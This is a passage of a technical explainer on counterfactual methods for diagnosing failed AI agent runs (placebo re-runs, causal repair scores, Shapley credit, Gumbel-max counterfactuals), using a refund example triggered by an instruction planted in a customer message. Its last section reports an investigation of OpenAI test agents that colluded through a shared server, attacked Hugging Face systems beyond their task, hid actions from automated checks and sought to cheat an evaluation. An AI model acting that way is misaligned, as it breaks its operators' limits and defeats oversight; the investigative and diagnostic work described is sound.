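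The first result comes from changing the environment, so it is only a rough guide to what correcting a history would do. In the third result, the synthetic history consisted of cooperative rounds, and the effect was smaller for weaker models.

Editing the history doesn't change the environment, so it measures only the effect of what the agent is shown. If the earlier mistake also changed the environment, the edit can create a situation that could never have occurred. After step 4, for example, the corrected history would show that the agent had refused the refund, while the shop's database would show a payment. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to restart from before the payment or correct both the history and the database.

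Shortening a history can also affect the agent, regardless of what was deleted. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested for this in conversations where a user reveals a task bit by bit. They replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's messages, and scored the new final answer from 0 to 1. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the score rose by 0.027 on average. In a subset of 264 conversations, they also repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The score rose by 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, so length explains very little of the gain.

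Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7 percent of these, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure probably overstates the effect of the edits, because they compared each new score with the original one rather than with an unedited re-run, and they had about six chances per conversation to find an improvement. They set the temperature to 0, but hosted models' outputs can still vary at that setting.

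### Thirteen diagnoses of one 44-step run

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used placebo re-runs to score diagnoses by their consequences. Their agents work in a simulated back office of an online shop, with tools for reading records, paying refunds and sending e-mails. A diagnosing model receives the full record of a failed run and learns that it failed, but not why. It names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, checks that every recorded result recurs exactly, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. The score is

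ρ̂(t, a′) = (successes with a′) / k − (successes with aₜ) / k

where t is the chosen step, a′ the replacement, aₜ the agent's original action, and k the number of continuations for each, which was 5. Canale and Soulis call this score causal repair.

In one run of 44 steps, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It failed because the e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models diagnosed the run, and their answers included these:

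| Step | Replacement | Success with it | Success with the placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A different e-mail to the customer | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| 34 | Look up one of the customer's orders | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

The repair in the last row did harm. The automatic check had found no fault with the original refunds, so the repair replaced a correct amount, €2.66, with a wrong one. The placebo at step 42 did fairly well because it repeated the correct refund and then let the agent write a new e-mail. The placebo at step 43 sent the faulty e-mail again, so the agent could succeed only by noticing the problem and sending another e-mail.

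Five continuations leave a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that works in small samples, runs from about 57 to 100 percent for 5 out of 5 and from about 4 to 62 percent for 1 out of 5. The two intervals overlap slightly, which doesn't rule out a difference. If the two success rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about 5 percent of the time. For 3 out of 5 against 0 out of 5, the figure is about 17 percent, so the advantage of looking up the order at step 34 could easily be chance.

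Nine of the 13 models chose step 43, and their e-mails succeeded in 43 of 45 continuations. This is strong evidence that a good e-mail repairs the run. However, all nine comparisons use the same five placebo re-runs, so more placebo re-runs would be the most useful addition.

### Repairing a run and agreeing on the step

Canale and Soulis ran this test on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a causal repair of +51.3 points (95 percent interval 40 to 63), and the lowest score was +32.3. No two of the 13 models differed clearly after correction for the number of comparisons, so their order means little. For 5 of the failures, no model produced a repair in any continuation.

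Canale and Soulis also restarted each run at a random step with the original action kept. The agents succeeded in 27.7 percent of these placebo continuations, so a worthless repair tested at the same steps might have seemed to have that success rate. For the 13 models, the placebo removed between 2 and 12 points, because the models mostly chose steps from which the agent seldom recovered by itself. Canale and Soulis are therefore wrong to describe 27.7 percent as the amount it removes from every score. The correction depends on the step, so each step needs its own placebo.

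Canale and Soulis then tested whether the models that agreed most with the others on where a run went wrong were also the best at repairing it. For each model, they counted how often it chose the step that most of the others chose. The rank correlation between this agreement and causal repair was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the others most often, on 87 percent of the failures, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

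This suggests that naming a step and repairing a run are partly separate skills, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. When Canale and Soulis split the failures into two random halves and ranked the models by causal repair on each, the two rankings correlated at only 0.47 on average, which limits how highly causal repair can correlate with any other measure.

Individual diagnoses vary even more. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the failures a second time, it chose the same step for 74 percent of them, and its causal repair for a single failure differed by 21 points on average. Asking for several diagnoses of an incident and testing each is therefore worthwhile.

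The same score can measure interventions made during a run. In this version, a supervising model could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it diagnosed the failures afterwards and +30.6 when it supervised the same runs. Its live interventions came early, and 81 percent of them made the agent read something, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. Three other models showed no clear difference in score between the two roles.

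These figures describe persistent failures by fairly weak agents. Canale and Soulis kept a run only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and succeeded in at most one of five placebo re-runs from the run's first irreversible action. One small model produced 41 of the 62 runs they kept.

### Why early steps look important

When an investigator redraws a step, the agent also makes every later choice again. In the refund run, this makes harmless early steps look as important as the decision:

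| Restart just before | Steps the agent takes again | Successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 to 5 | 75 |
| Step 2 | 2 to 5 | 75 |
| Step 3 | 3 to 5 | 75 |
| Step 4 | 4 and 5 | 2 |
| Step 5 | 5 | 0 |

The new decision at step 3 causes the 75-point improvement over the recorded run, which failed. The improvement seems to come from restarting at step 1, but opening the message again changes nothing.

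Shah therefore takes the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval entirely above zero. In this case it is step 3, because the interval for step 4 runs from 0 to about 5 percent. After step 3, the agent is committed to the refund.

The rule's result can depend on the number of re-runs. If 20 of 1,000 restarts before step 4 succeed, the rate is still 2 percent, but the interval now runs from about 1 to 3 percent. The rule would then point to the payment, even though the agent has not changed. An investigator can avoid this by setting a minimum effect in advance, such as 10 percentage points.

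Another solution is to subtract each row of the table from the one above it. The differences are 0 for steps 1 and 2, 73 for step 3 and 2 for step 4. This is equivalent to the placebo comparison, since keeping the original action at step 3 and continuing is the same as restarting just before step 4.

Some runs have no clear point of commitment, which a tool that always names one step would hide. *Before the Fall* uses replay to search for the shortest opening part of a run that leads to the failure. In 25 natural failures by small, locally run agents, it found such a point partway through 13. Another 5 failed even when replayed from the start, and 7 gave unstable results. Unstable results were more common, at 23 of 50, in runs where the researchers had planted a subtle fault in the agent's evidence, memory or tool arguments.

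### Sharing the credit between two errors

Some failures need two errors. Suppose one agent proposes a refund that the rules forbid, and a second agent, whose job is to check proposals, approves it. On a fresh attempt, each would make its error 30 percent of the time, and the shop loses money only if both do. The chance of failure depends on which of the recorded errors the investigator keeps:

| Errors kept | Chance of failure |
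|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| The proposal only | 0.3 |
| The approval only | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

Together, the two errors raised the chance of failure from 0.09 to 1, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing the proposal while keeping the approval lowers the chance of failure by 0.7, and so does redrawing the approval while keeping the proposal. Adding these two effects gives 1.4, which is more than 0.91 because it counts part of the damage twice.

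The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, solves this by averaging over the orders in which the errors could be added. The proposal raises the chance of failure by 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it comes first and by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it comes second:

φ = ½ (0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455

The approval gets the same share, and the two add up to 0.91. Shah simulated such a failure with a third step that had no influence. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and about 0 for the third, with a total of 0.909.

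A Shapley value calculated this way measures how far an agent departed from its usual behavior, not how much it is to blame. If the checking agent would wrongly approve 90 percent of the time, the proposal's share rises to 0.665 and the approval's falls to 0.065, because giving the checker a second try would rarely help. The shop should still replace that checker. To measure what a good checker would have changed, the investigator has to set the checker's answer to the correct one instead of redrawing it.

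The method also requires the investigator to keep a later action while redrawing an earlier one. This can produce nonsense, such as an approval for a refund that nobody proposed. A run of 50 steps has 2⁵⁰ (more than a quadrillion) combinations of kept and redrawn steps, so Shah's software samples random orders of the steps. The method makes sense for two or three suspicious steps that the simpler tests have already picked out.

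### Three tools that look for a repair

DoVer, CausalFlow and REFLECT all change something in a failed run and look for a better outcome. They differ in what they change and in how they find out whether it worked:

| | DoVer | CausalFlow | REFLECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of step | A model suggests one for each attempt within the run | It tries the steps in turn | A model suggests one |
| Change | A new plan, or new instructions from the coordinating agent | Up to three corrected versions of the step | A repair message matched to the diagnosis |
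| Test | Three continuations | Re-execution, or a model's prediction of the outcome | Replay, after which the model revises its diagnosis |
| Result | Success in 18% to 49% of continuations | Repairs for 43% of failed runs | More accurate locations than other methods using the same diagnosing model |

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts AGDebugger to run without a person. A long run often contains several attempts, each with its own plan and mistake, so DoVer divides the run at each new plan and looks for a repair in every part. The continuations succeeded 17.6 percent of the time on two sets of web-based tasks from the Who&When collection, 27.5 percent on a set of easier tasks and 49.0 percent on mathematics problems.

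DoVer also judges the diagnosis behind each repair. It counts a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of three continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instructions in at least two but make little or no progress. One diagnosis was that the browsing agent couldn't find a file, but that agent had already opened it. Telling it to open the file again made no difference, which correctly counted against the diagnosis.

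Many of DoVer's tests were inconclusive, ranging from 29 percent on the easier web tasks to 67 percent on the hardest, often because the agents didn't carry out the instructions. One browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added one and improved how the agent handled PDF files, DoVer could repair three of the cases that had been inconclusive.

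DoVer has no placebo re-runs, so some of its confirmed diagnoses may be due to luck. If an agent recovers by itself in 28 percent of re-runs, as in Canale and Soulis's random restarts, at least two of three continuations will succeed 19 percent of the time. At the 6.9 percent that Luan and colleagues found for unguided re-runs of other systems, this happens about 1 percent of the time. DoVer's own rate of spontaneous recovery could be inside or outside this range. DoVer confirmed between 15 and 35 percent of its diagnoses on web tasks, so luck could account for more than half of these confirmations at the higher recovery rate but few at the lower one.

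*CausalFlow* repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs. It labels a step responsible if any of three replacements makes the run succeed. When the rest of the run involves chance, a step can pass this test by luck. If a failed run has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on any re-run, three useless replacements will produce at least one success 27 percent of the time. Over ten steps, the chance that at least one is wrongly labeled responsible is 96 percent.

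Most of CausalFlow's repairs, 354 of 555, also rest on predictions. It re-executed the steps only for programming tasks. For mathematics, web questions and medical browsing, a model predicted whether the changed run would succeed. The programming figures are also inconsistent, because the published table lists 523 successes and 488 failures, a total of 1,011, among 947 tasks. The overall repair rate of 42.7 percent is therefore weak evidence of how often the repairs would work if carried out.

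*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a repair mainly to improve the diagnosis. If the patched run succeeds where the original failed, the diagnosing model uses both outcomes as evidence to reassess which step was at fault. Lin and colleagues report that, among methods with the same diagnosing model, REFLECT was the most accurate on all four of their benchmarks, with the largest gains on structured records of tool use. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, REFLECT also includes placebo re-runs and repairs at deliberately wrong steps, which the other two tools lack. However, it runs these controls at a temperature of 0.2 and the real repairs at 0, so the comparison varies both the repair and the temperature.

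### Why a successful repair may not identify the cause

A failure can often be repaired in more than one place. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy or making it pay the right amount would each make the run succeed, and both repairs get full credit. An investigator who found only the second repair might conclude that the agent can't calculate refunds.

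A repair can also work by giving the agent information it never had. In a question-answering task, replacing the last step with the right answer fixes every failure without explaining why any of them happened. Canale and Soulis limit this by allowing a single tool call and discarding or shortening free text, so the diagnosing model can't coach the agent. DoVer's new instructions and REFLECT's repair messages leave more room for coaching.

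General advice causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose an investigator adds "check the rules before you act" just before step 3, and the refund agent then refuses. The investigator can test whether the same message works equally well at other steps, such as step 1 or step 2. If it does, the agent benefits from reminders, but there is little evidence that step 3 caused the error.

The most effective repair method can be the least informative about why a failure occurred. On CausalFlow's programming tasks, a rival method that has the model criticize and rewrite its own program repaired 80 percent of failures, against 41 percent for CausalFlow. An engineer would reasonably prefer the rival method for its repair rate, but it made larger changes and never tested which step had caused the failure.

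The opposite mistake is to rule out a step as a cause because correcting it didn't help. The agent may have ignored the correction, as in DoVer's inconclusive cases, or another error may have made the run fail anyway. In the failures Canale and Soulis studied, causal repair gained an average of 13.4 points where the check had found three or more kinds of error, compared with 71.3 points where the only problem was a missing refund.

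An investigator needs a narrower experiment to claim a cause. The change should remove only the suspected factor, failures should become rarer than in the placebo re-runs, and the same kind of change elsewhere should have little effect. In the refund run, the investigator would delete the planted instruction from the customer's message and, in separate re-runs, delete a harmless sentence of similar length from the same message. If only the first deletion reduces refunds, the investigator can say that the instruction made refunds more likely, but not that it caused this particular refund.

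### What it costs to test every step

Suppose a run has N steps, each continuation is as long as the part of the run it replaces, and the investigator restarts the agent n times before every step. This takes

n × N(N + 1) / 2

model calls. With N = 50 and n = 100, the total is 127,500. The placebo re-runs cost nothing extra as long as the investigator only redraws actions, because each step's placebo is a restart before the next step. Testing a forced action at every step needs a further set of continuations.

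The model's input grows faster than the number of calls, because every call repeats the history. Doubling the length of the run multiplies the input by almost eight. If each step adds 2,500 tokens, the 127,500 calls contain about 10.7 billion input tokens, which cost about $10,700 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Providers often cache recently processed text and charge less for it. If they charge a tenth of the price, the input costs about $1,400, and the model's output is extra. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) cites a study in which reused text made up about 59.5 percent of the estimated cost of running agents, even with caching.

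Running five continuations per step takes far fewer calls, but the total is still large across many runs. For a run of 66 steps, the average in Canale and Soulis's collection, it takes about 11,000 calls. This is a sixth of the 66,074 calls in the entire study, which tested only the steps that a model had chosen.

An investigator can avoid most of the calls by starting with a rough search. Restarting 20 times before every fifth step of a 50-step run takes 5,500 calls. If the chance of success falls sharply between two of these points near the middle, restarting 100 times before each of the four steps between them takes about 11,000 more. The total is around an eighth of the calls needed for the full test. The rough search is less useful when success declines gradually, as it did in most of the runs that Shen and colleagues studied. It can also miss a rise and a fall that cancel out between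 two test points.

Testing more steps also produces more false alarms. With 95 percent confidence intervals, about two or three of 50 steps will appear to have an effect even if none does. The investigator should therefore repeat the test on the steps that stand out, using new continuations, and report the effect from the second test. The first estimate is likely to be too high, because those steps stood out partly by luck.

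## Counterfactuals when the run cannot be repeated

The shop can delete the planted instruction and re-run the refund agent to learn how often runs from that point would have ended differently. It may also want to know whether this particular refund to this customer would have gone out anyway. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) compare such questions to medical malpractice cases, where a patient has to show that the injury would not have occurred without the breach in care.

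Re-runs can't answer the second question, what the agent would have done with the same random draws as in the original run, because its choice was partly chance and every re-run makes new draws. Ten thousand re-runs would only give a very precise estimate of how often the agent makes a given choice.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, calls the first kind of question an intervention and the second a counterfactual. He answers a counterfactual in three moves:

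1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the hidden circumstances. For the refund, these include the random draws behind the model's words.
2. Action: change one thing, such as the customer's message, and leave those circumstances alone.
3. Prediction: work out what follows.

A re-run consists of the second and third moves without the first.

### Keeping the luck of the original run

Suppose the agent had a 70 percent chance of paying another customer a refund, and paid it. With an edited message, the chance would have been 40 percent. One way to model the randomness is to draw a number between 0 and 1. The agent pays if the number is below 0.7 with the original message, or below 0.4 with the edited one.

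The agent paid, so the number was below 0.7. The chance that it was also below 0.4 is

0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 57 percent

A re-run with new random draws would end in a refund 40 percent of the time. The counterfactual probability for this run is higher because the original refund is evidence that its random draws favored a refund.

Oberst and Sontag extended this idea to any number of options with the Gumbel-max method. Each option j has a probability pⱼ and gets its own random noise gⱼ. The agent takes the option with the largest total:

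choice = the j with the largest log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

Each uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. The double logarithm turns these numbers into noise that follows a Gumbel distribution, so each option is chosen with exactly its probability pⱼ.

To analyze a past choice, the investigator draws many sets of noise and keeps only those that produce the recorded choice. The investigator then adds the same noise to the new log probabilities and counts how often each option is chosen. With two options, this gives the same 57 percent.

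The method has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome can change to a different option only if that option's probability has risen relative to that of the recorded one. If a run ended in a refund and the edit had raised the chance of a refund from 70 to 80 percent, the method would conclude that this run would certainly have ended in a refund again, although fresh re-runs would still end without one 20 percent of the time.

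### Why the data cannot settle the answer

The 57 percent depends on an assumption about how the same random number determines the agent's decision after the message is edited. With the edited message, the agent might instead pay when its number is above 0.6. It would still pay 40 percent of the time, but the recorded refund would recur only if the number was between 0.6 and 0.7.

| Assumption about the luck | Chance that this refund recurs |
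|---|---|
| Low numbers favor paying with both messages | 57% |
| The edited message gets fresh luck | 40% |
| Low numbers favor paying with the original message, high numbers with the edited one | 14% |

Under all three assumptions, re-runs would end in a refund 70 percent of the time with the original message and 40 percent of the time with the edited one. Telling the assumptions apart would require seeing the outcomes of both messages under the same randomness, and the original run shows the outcome of only one.

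With more options, the answers can differ completely. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, here relabeled as the agent's options:

| Option | Original probability | Probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 25% | 0% |
| Refund (what happened) | 25% | 25% |
| Pass the case to a person | 30% | 25% |
| Ask for proof | 20% | 50% |

Suppose the agent's number falls on a line divided into four segments, one per option, in the table's order. The agent would then certainly have passed the case to a person, even though the edit made that option less likely. With the last two segments swapped, the agent would certainly have asked for proof. The Gumbel-max method gives a 77 percent chance of another refund and a 23 percent chance of asking for proof. This seems the most sensible of the three answers, but no number of re-runs could confirm it.

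An investigator can avoid choosing by reporting the whole range. In the two-option case, the probability that the edit would have prevented the refund is between 43 and 86 percent. For the original refund run, the earlier restarts showed that at least 80 percent of refunds depended on the planted instruction, so the probability that deleting it would have prevented this refund is between 80 and 100 percent. The 80 percent figure comes from only 100 restarts of each kind, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 50 to 92 percent.

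For a single word, the code may be enough to settle the question even when the data isn't. The sampler that picks the word is ordinary software, so someone with the code and the original random number could compute what it would have picked. But a common textbook sampler works like the line of segments, so its pick depends on which words happen to be neighbors in the model's vocabulary. The result would be correct for that program, but the shop would learn very little about its agent from it.

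### From one choice to a whole text

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) build the Gumbel-max method into a language model. Their program saves the state of the random-number generator at every token so it can recreate the same noise later. As with Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored copies, reusing only the original seed isn't enough when the model restarts partway through a text.

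In one example, Chatzi and colleagues took a model's sad story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, and had the model write the rest again. The story diverged after a few words when the model used fresh noise. Reusing the original noise kept it the same for longer, but the captain now got her lost love back, because the new name had changed the probabilities enough to alter the ending. Across 4,000 edited answers from two models with about 8 billion parameters, reusing the original noise produced texts closer to the originals than fresh noise did.

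If nobody saved the random number generator's states, an investigator can infer noise that fits the recorded text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does. Using saved states and inferring noise both require the original model's probabilities for the possible next words in the edited context, so neither works if the provider has withdrawn the model or returns only text.

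Keeping the noise for each word can also preserve the number of the option the agent chose rather than its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the edited scene, the animal is a lion and option 2 is to face it. Because the agent picked "2" before, keeping the noise makes "2" more likely, even though a cautious agent would avoid that option.

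Their solution is to sort actions into categories by meaning, such as cautious and bold, and carry over the luck at the category level. They tested it on 250 short biographies by altering the model GPT-2 XL so that it wrote about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4 percent of cases with their method and 40 percent with the word-level one. Their method was designed to keep the profession, so this mainly confirms that it works as intended. The method did less well when a language model chose the categories. In a test on Reddit comments with Llama 3.2 1B, the category changed in 41 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for the word-level method.

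It makes more sense to apply shared noise to one decision in an agent's run, with the options grouped by meaning, than to everything the agent wrote. Once a tool returns a different result, the noise that picked the 400th word of the original run applies to a word in an unrelated sentence.

### When the model or its environment is gone

An investigator may be unable to run the original agent, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where outside investigators did not have the model. Every substitute for rerunning the agent replaces something real with an approximation, and any errors in the approximation carry over into the answer.

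Oberst and Sontag built an example in which counterfactuals were badly wrong. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose doctors treated them well. They then removed the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the data, fitted a model of how patients' conditions change, and derived a new treatment policy from it. According to the counterfactuals, the new policy would have done better than the doctors, and about 10 percent of the patients had died but would probably have lived under it. In the full simulator, the new policy did worse than the doctors. In one patient's case, it stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, yet the patient went home in all five counterfactual versions. The fault could be found by reading individual cases like this one, but not from the averages.

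If a simulator of the environment exists, a language model can use it to investigate an agent's decision. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a tool that does this for self-driving cars. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, for example, the language model can have the simulator add or remove a vehicle, make one act differently from a chosen moment, or report what one was doing. The model revises its explanation after each round, for up to ten rounds. In one case, the simulation showed that the car would have had to slow down if it had stayed in its lane, because another vehicle was cutting in.

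The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios and compared its explanations with those the same models gave without the simulator. The average correctness rating was higher with AXIS for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. AXIS's explanations helped a reader predict a car's goal more often for four of the models, but helped with predicting its next action for only two. The prediction scores have standard errors of about 10 points, so most of the differences in prediction could be due to chance.

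The ratings probably overstate the quality of AXIS's explanations. They came from another language model, Claude 3.5, instead of human readers. For each question, the researchers also used the AXIS round that Claude rated best, while the comparison explanations had only one attempt. AXIS did poorly when a vehicle behaved irrationally or was hidden from view. Its language models assumed that everyone followed the rules of the road, so they never tested what would happen if a driver broke them. An investigator of the refund could make a similar mistake by never testing whether the customer's message was an attack.

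AXIS also needs a simulator that predicts how the agents would react. Gyevnár and colleagues had one because their cars followed known planning programs. A simulated shop would supply the environment for a language-model agent, but another model would have to replace the unavailable original, so the results would describe the replacement's behavior.

### Exact answers from explicit rules

Some agents follow rules that anyone can read. One example is a behavior tree, a diagram of checks and actions that is common in robots and computer games. The program works through the tree from left to right, and fixed rules determine which part it tries next. Unlike the fitted trees described earlier, which approximate an agent's policy, a behavior tree is the policy itself.

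*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a program that calculates answers to counterfactual questions about behaviour trees. The running example is a robot that gives people memory exercises. If someone asks why the robot ended a session instead of repeating a sequence, the program might answer that the user's frustration was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. The program finds this by rebuilding the recorded situation, changing one variable at a time, and computing the result. If no single change produces the other decision, it changes two variables together, then three, up to a limit.

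In tests on randomly generated trees, Love and colleagues changed one variable in each of 1,800 comparisons. The robot's behavior changed in 706 of them, and in all 706 the program's list of explanations included the variable responsible. The lists had three entries on average and up to 27, so the right cause was often one of several candidates.

These answers are exact only if the tree's steps involve no chance and the program knows which variables affect which others. If the program's model is missing one of those links, it can't find explanations that depend on that link.

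A language model has no such tree, but the harness around it often has fixed rules. Suppose the shop's harness sends every refund above €100 to a person for approval, and the agent paid €80. The investigator can be certain that the same request for €120 would have gone to a person. But the investigator can't tell from the rule whether the agent would still have requested €120, because that depends on the model.

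### Predictions by a language model

The easiest substitute is to show a language model the transcript with one step changed and ask how the run would have ended. *CausalFlow* relied on such predictions for most of its repairs. Human reviewers audited 30 repairs from each of its two browsing benchmarks and agreed with 90.9 percent of the predicted successes on general web questions and 86.2 percent on medical ones. *CausalFlow* lowers its repair rates accordingly, from 21.9 to 19.9 percent for the general questions and from 44.5 to 38.4 percent for the medical ones.

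The auditors judged the predictions without running the changed agents, so these figures don't show how often a prediction matches a real execution. The figures also cover only predicted successes, so they leave out any repairs that would have worked but were predicted to fail.

The model that proposed the repairs was also given the correct answer to each task and instructed not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on web questions fell from 21.9 percent to about 1 percent. Many of those repairs may therefore have worked by passing the answer to the agent.

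While a team still has a working agent, it can test its predictor by changing steps in some past runs, recording the predicted outcomes, then executing the changed runs and comparing the actual outcomes with the predictions. The comparison should list predicted successes and predicted failures separately, because overall accuracy can mislead. If only 28 percent of continuations succeed, always predicting failure gives 72 percent accuracy.

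### Choosing an alternative worth asking about

All these methods can produce far more alternatives than anyone can use. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) proposes five criteria for judging alternatives when the agent learns by trial and error. A useful alternative should lead to the other outcome, do so with high certainty, be reachable, be plausible, and be recent.

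An alternative is reachable if different choices or chance events could have led to it from some point in the real run. It is plausible if such a situation might really occur. Recency means that the change comes close in time to the decision or result in question, which leaves fewer intermediate events to make assumptions about. With the invented figures from earlier, some alternatives for the refund run compare like this:

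| Alternative | Reachable | Plausible | Steps before the payment | Refund avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passes the case to a person | Yes, it did so in 7 of 100 restarts | Yes | 1 | 99% |
| The message arrives without the planted instruction | Yes, if the customer writes something else | Yes | 3 | 95% |
| The order record contains only the word "refuse" | Only through a database fault | No | 2 | Not worth testing |
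| The history shows a refusal, but the database shows a payment | No | No | 0 | Meaningless |

Recency should only decide between alternatives that are otherwise about equally good. If recency came first, the best alternative would always be to block the payment at step 4, which doesn't explain why the agent wanted to pay. The first two rows are both worth reporting because the first concerns the agent's decision and the second what prompted it.

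In a user study, Gajcin found that counterfactuals chosen by criteria like these helped people understand an agent better than counterfactuals from an earlier method did. The search worked poorly in a simulated bike-sharing system because there were so many possible actions. A language-model agent can write almost anything, so no search can cover all its possible actions. Taking alternatives from what the agent did in restarts is more practical or, if the model is no longer available, from stored runs in which it handled similar requests.

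## How outside investigators reconstructed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had the agents' transcripts, but they couldn't run the model that produced most of them.

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared server that supplied software packages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. They got into its production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and on July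 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The actions came from logs on a code sandbox, according to a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The security company Elastic says Hugging Face had to use its own AI analysis agents because the safety filters of commercial models blocked the attack material. Hugging Face inferred that the attacking agents were trying to steal the solutions to a test.

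Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had more evidence, including what the agents had written before acting. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and came to a different view of the motive. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Seven agreed questions

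On July 29, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks that allowed them to use only the intended flaw |
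| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the main message board on July 8, found exposed Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and began the main attack on July 11 |
| How did they reason? | Most wanted to learn how the test was scored, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
| Did they work together? | Yes, in projects that involved dozens or hundreds of agents |
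| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat |

### Three visits and a growing set of transcripts

The original plan was for a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and the evidence grew each time:

| Visit | Transcripts | Share of the relevant activity they contained |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Unknown |
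| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To see what this search had missed, the investigators sampled 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, but the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and got the figure of 30 percent.

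For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule, supplying the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained the board's address. There were 1,196, some already in the earlier set. A rule like this is better for an outside investigation because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about which agents mattered.

The investigators also learned from the fuller set that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, not a stage in one of the agents' projects as they had thought. The name usually belonged to a coordinator that sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

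### From 1.2 million entries to 70,000 messages

The investigators also had a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Entries had to be short, so agents cut larger files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. About 1,048,000 entries, or 87 percent, were pieces of 5,855 files, so a chart of the raw entries would have shown mostly file transfers.

To correct for this, the investigators weighted each piece by 1/n, where n is the number of pieces in its file, so that every file counted once. They also identified about 63,000 separate messages. A few thousand more items that they could not classify with confidence brought the total to over 70,000 messages and files. They then used fixed text patterns to sort the messages into categories such as questions, results and shared information.

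The 1.2 million entries all began with a prefix that the agents used for messages. The same part of the server held another 18.8 million entries without the prefix. An OpenAI researcher helped check these, and they did not look like deliberate communication.

### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts showed roughly when each run started and ended, but not when each action took place. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to recover this information.

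Agents sometimes see a clock, however. A command may print the date, or a website's reply may include the time. The investigators wrote a program to collect these sightings and discard any that did not fit the order of the transcript. For an entry i between sightings at entries a and b, the estimated time is

tᵢ = tₐ + (tᵦ − tₐ) × (i − a)/(b − a)

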